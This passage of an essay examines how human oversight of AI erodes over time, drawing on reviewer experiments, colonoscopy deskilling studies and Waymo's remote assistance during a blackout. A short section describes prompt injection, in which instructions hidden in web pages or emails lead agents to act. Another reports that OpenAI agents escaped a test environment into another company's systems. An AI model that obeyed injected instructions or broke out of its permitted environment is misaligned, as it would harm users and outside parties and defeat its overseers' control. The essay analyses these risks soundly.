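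*Counting the Bandages* (2026) ran a cleaner experiment, fixing the error rate and counting the checks, with an AI model as the reviewer instead of a person. The model could look up the facts behind a draft, and nine lookups covered every line. In one test, 30 per cent of the drafts contained an error, but the experimenters told the model that only 3 per cent did. It then made about seven fewer lookups per draft and let errors through in 22.5 per cent of cases, compared with none when it was not misled. Whenever it looked up the line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so the false figure did harm only by leading it to skip checks.

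In another of these tests, the model made either no lookups or all nine in 96 per cent of its reviews, and it switched between the two at an error rate somewhere between 2 and 5 per cent. If people behaved like this, they would stop checking almost at once when an AI's errors became rare enough, rather than gradually checking less as it improved. An AI reviewer is only a rough guide to a human one, though, and the same experiment on people would be better evidence.

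People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, and extra effort may not fix this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) again found this effect in a field experiment in which people labelled images. They were not checking an AI, but anyone who reviews a good AI's output is also looking for something rare. In one of the studies, combining more people's judgements made the miss rate worse when only 10 per cent of images contained a target.

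A majority vote misses more targets than a single reviewer would when the average reviewer misses more than half of them. If seven reviewers each miss 60 per cent and err independently, a majority vote misses 71 per cent. If one objection is enough to trigger a closer look, the group misses only about 3 per cent but raises more false alarms.

The pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate, according to an analysis by Bastani and Cachon cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026). Suppose a careful check takes a reviewer a dollar's worth of effort, and her employer knows she checked only if she catches an error. If one document in 20 has an error, a reward of $20 per catch compensates her for checking. If one in 2,000 does, the reward has to be $2,000, because $20 per catch would average one cent per check.

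### Endoscopists without their AI

Someone who can spot an AI's mistakes may still be unable to do the work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did many procedures without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days when the AI was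 off, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per thousand, with a 95 per cent interval of 16 to 105.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. But the centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took patients from the waiting list. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, so they may have found fewer adenomas because they were hurrying. In the paper's supplementary analysis, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is still below the old unaided rate. Either the loss of skill was larger than the help the AI gave, or something else had lowered detection both with and without the AI.

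A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among endoscopists after researchers took away their AI tool. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the tool. They measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

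| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's performance had changed significantly by the end of the trial. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after people stop using AI. Even a temporary effect would matter to a clinic whose AI fails suddenly, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones. But the trial is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the Polish drop had little to do with AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

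Both studies measured the skill of individual doctors, not the judgement of organizations. No manager in Poland had decided that unaided detection no longer mattered. The trial kept the fallback in use, since 47 per cent of the later procedures were done without AI, and those procedures also tested the fallback in real use. A clinic that used AI every day would give its doctors less unaided practice and would have no figures to show whether their skill had declined.

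### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in uncertain cases a car sometimes sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it can go. The assistants answer these requests but don't drive the cars, and a car waits until it gets an answer.

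Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator the most detailed account. The cars had few problems at first, but at about 5 pm their requests began to far exceed the usual number, and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for answers, and at about 5.55 pm the company suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

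SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve robotaxis by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to be the number of stops, not the number of cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

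Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The human fallback staff were presumably competent, but there were too few of them that evening. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The number on the night of the power cut may have been different.

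A ratio like that can look generous for years. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average 30 need help at once, and the number will hardly ever pass 50, so 70 assistants seem more than enough. Now suppose a power cut affects 800 of the cars, and each of those needs help a quarter of the time. About 220 cars then need help, three times as many as there are assistants. The shortfall would never show up on ordinary days, because the cars don't all get stuck for the same reason. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, adds that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants who dealt with each car separately might struggle to clear the jam.

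Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the confirmation requests date from the company's early deployment and were "effective during smaller outages", and that the company was refining them to suit its current scale. This is good evidence that the procedure had not kept up with the fleet, like the generator that starts perfectly but can no longer power a building that has grown. To tell whether Waymo had grown complacent, we would need to know whether anyone there had estimated how many requests a citywide blackout would bring, and what they did with the estimate.

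The remedies Waymo has described mostly reduce the need for help. Cars now receive information that they are in a blackout and request help less often, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an alert. At a hearing in March, company representatives would not say when they would increase their capacity to respond, while a city supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, wanted a workforce that could expand in an emergency. Fewer requests are an improvement, but they also make it easier to justify a small team, and the next event that stops many cars at once may not be a power cut.

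### Do errors and outages keep people alert?

Today's AI tools make visible mistakes, and their services sometimes go down. On this view, these failures regularly remind users that they may need a fallback, so they are less likely to neglect it than the owner of a generator that nobody has needed for 20 years.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who draft records with AI, found that they checked about 70 per cent of the drafts on average. Those who had encountered errors checked more thoroughly, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. The survey did not establish whether they neglected the rest or sensibly concentrated on risky passages. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also described checking more when the stakes were high, though some realized only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus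 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), data from the AI company Anthropic suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often, so they may have replaced one kind of oversight with another.

Some evidence even suggests that people trust automation too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarizes research in which people relied more on automated diagnosis as it became more reliable, but their reliance rose less than the improvement justified. By that standard, such people would be checking too much.

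The reminders work only for errors that people notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing faults that gave no outward sign. They had run generic checks that were unlikely to expose those faults. The difficulty of the task also matters. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier work in which people thought worse of a predictive model when it failed on tasks described as easy than when it failed on difficult ones. An AI that fails only on hard problems may therefore do little to make its users more careful, even though they are least able to check its work on those problems.

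Each outage also tests the human fallback, but outages become rarer as the supplier improves, and short ones are a weak test. Staff may wait an hour or switch to another company's AI, and neither shows whether they could do a week's work by hand. A firm that wants to learn from an outage should record whether its staff waited or switched.

### Are AI developers relaxing their safeguards?

Barkett and colleagues make the fullest argument about developers, applying Vaughan's theory to the leading AI laboratories. Besides Challenger, they examine the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They find four mechanisms in these cases and argue that all four now operate together in AI development.

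| Mechanism | What they cite about AI | What is still analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Competition among a few laboratories, and between the United States and China | That people urging caution now have to prove the danger, as at NASA |
| False assurance from past success | Companies' use of test scores as evidence of safety | That each harmless release lowers the standard for the next |
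| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers who resigned and said products came first | That division of labour kept warnings from the people in charge |
| Weakened oversight | Safety policies that companies write, apply and enforce themselves | That this will fail as it did at Boeing |

The evidence on oversight is the most solid, because anyone can read the policies and see who enforces them. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and the comparison with AI is fair. Barkett and colleagues call this mechanism "erosion", but they also describe the regulation of AI as embryonic. Oversight that was never strong has not eroded, though the risk may be just as great.

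Their evidence for the other mechanisms is weaker. They cite four works for the claim that the burden of proof has shifted, but three date from 2018 or earlier and so can't describe how laboratories decide on releases today. The resignations don't fit structural secrecy well, because a researcher who leaves after managers heard a warning and launched anyway is describing pressure or a disagreement about risk.

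Barkett and colleagues concede much of this. They say they have no conclusive evidence and that "consistency is not proof". Resignations and revised policies could also fit companies that were learning under difficult conditions. They accept that people in AI talk about such dangers far more than people at NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, although they doubt that awareness is enough. They propose checking whether companies' safety policies become more permissive after a competitor's move, which would suggest slipping standards, or change after new safety findings, which would suggest learning. The paper doesn't run this test, but someone could do so now because the successive versions of the policies are public.

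Security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower argument, about agents that act on the output of language models, in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text may obey them, which is called prompt injection. In passages quoted by Willison (2025) under the same title, Rehberger criticizes vendors for letting untrustworthy model output trigger consequential actions, then dropping human oversight because "it worked last time".

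Unlike the broader argument, his has a clear standard for judging whether practice has slipped. Security engineers have long held that a program should not act on input from strangers without checking it. He is also right that a clean record is weak evidence about future attacks, since the chance of one depends on whether anybody has found it worth trying, and that can change in a day. But the essay's main passages assert that vendors have become less cautious without measuring the change. Showing it would require comparing which actions successive versions of the same product allow without asking the user. Willison, a software developer who shares the worry, wondered whether anyone would care before an attack had caused real and well-publicized economic harm.

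### AI incidents as near misses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating got out of their test environment and into another company's working systems. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's August report on the incident as a sign that their concern is no longer hypothetical. A public report is what one would hope for from a company that took the event as a warning, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI did, because NASA also filed a report each time it found a damaged O-ring. Better evidence will be whether OpenAI demands more of its next agents before testing them and whether it says in advance what result would make it stop.

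Waymo has described the power cut in both of the ways that near-miss researchers distinguish, as a disaster avoided and as a warning. In its December post, the company stressed that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. In January it told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the regulator's current proceeding should address. In both statements it presented the evening as a disaster avoided. Yet it had by then changed its software and its alerts, and in March its representatives apologized to the city and acknowledged that its communication had been unacceptable. On the evidence so far, Waymo has treated the stoppages as a warning about dark traffic lights and slow telephone lines, but it is much less clear whether it has taken them as a warning about the size of its human fallback.

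The 96 per cent figure is true but too reassuring, because it is based only on how each stop ended. A car that blocked a fire engine for ten minutes and then drove away would count as a success.

Outsiders usually have no such numbers. Waymo at first claimed that its count of stoppages was confidential, then released it. When Senator Ed Markey asked seven driverless-car companies about their remote staff, none disclosed how often those staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The cars' requests for help from these staff are the closest thing the industry has to a running count of near misses.

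### How AI differs from the older cases

NASA flew the same basic shuttle for 30 years, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so a clean record soon belongs to a model that is no longer used. Suppose a firm carefully checks 250 pieces of an AI's work each month and finds no errors, and its supplier changes the model every four months. By the rule of three, each model's 1,000 clean results rule out an error rate above 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Five years of clean results from a single model would lower that limit to 0.02 per cent, but this firm has to start counting again with each new model, so its limit never falls below 0.3 per cent.

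An earlier model's record is still some evidence about its successor, as the record of earlier rockets was for the shuttle. A new model is often better than the last, but it can be better on average and still worse at the one task a firm depends on. Users also learn where a particular model tends to go wrong, and that knowledge may mislead them about the next one. They are then like the AI reviewer working from an assumed error rate of 3 per cent when the true rate was 30. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating past releases as precedent rather than proof, and gathering fresh safety evidence for each generation.

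The other difference is whether people outside the organization still have the skill. When the US Navy wanted to bring back celestial navigation, the Merchant Marine Academy was still teaching it. If most firms in a trade hand the same task to AI within a few years, they may have no such institution to ask. The people who could do the task will retire, and their successors will never have learned it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that users regularly do their underlying work without AI, which would help as long as someone still knows what good work looks like. The paper also suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same.

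Some work done by AI was never done by people, so there is no manual skill to maintain. For example, an AI may read every message a large company receives, which its staff never did. If that AI fails, the company needs a plan for running at reduced capacity, such as a short list of messages that people will still read and a decision about which services to suspend.
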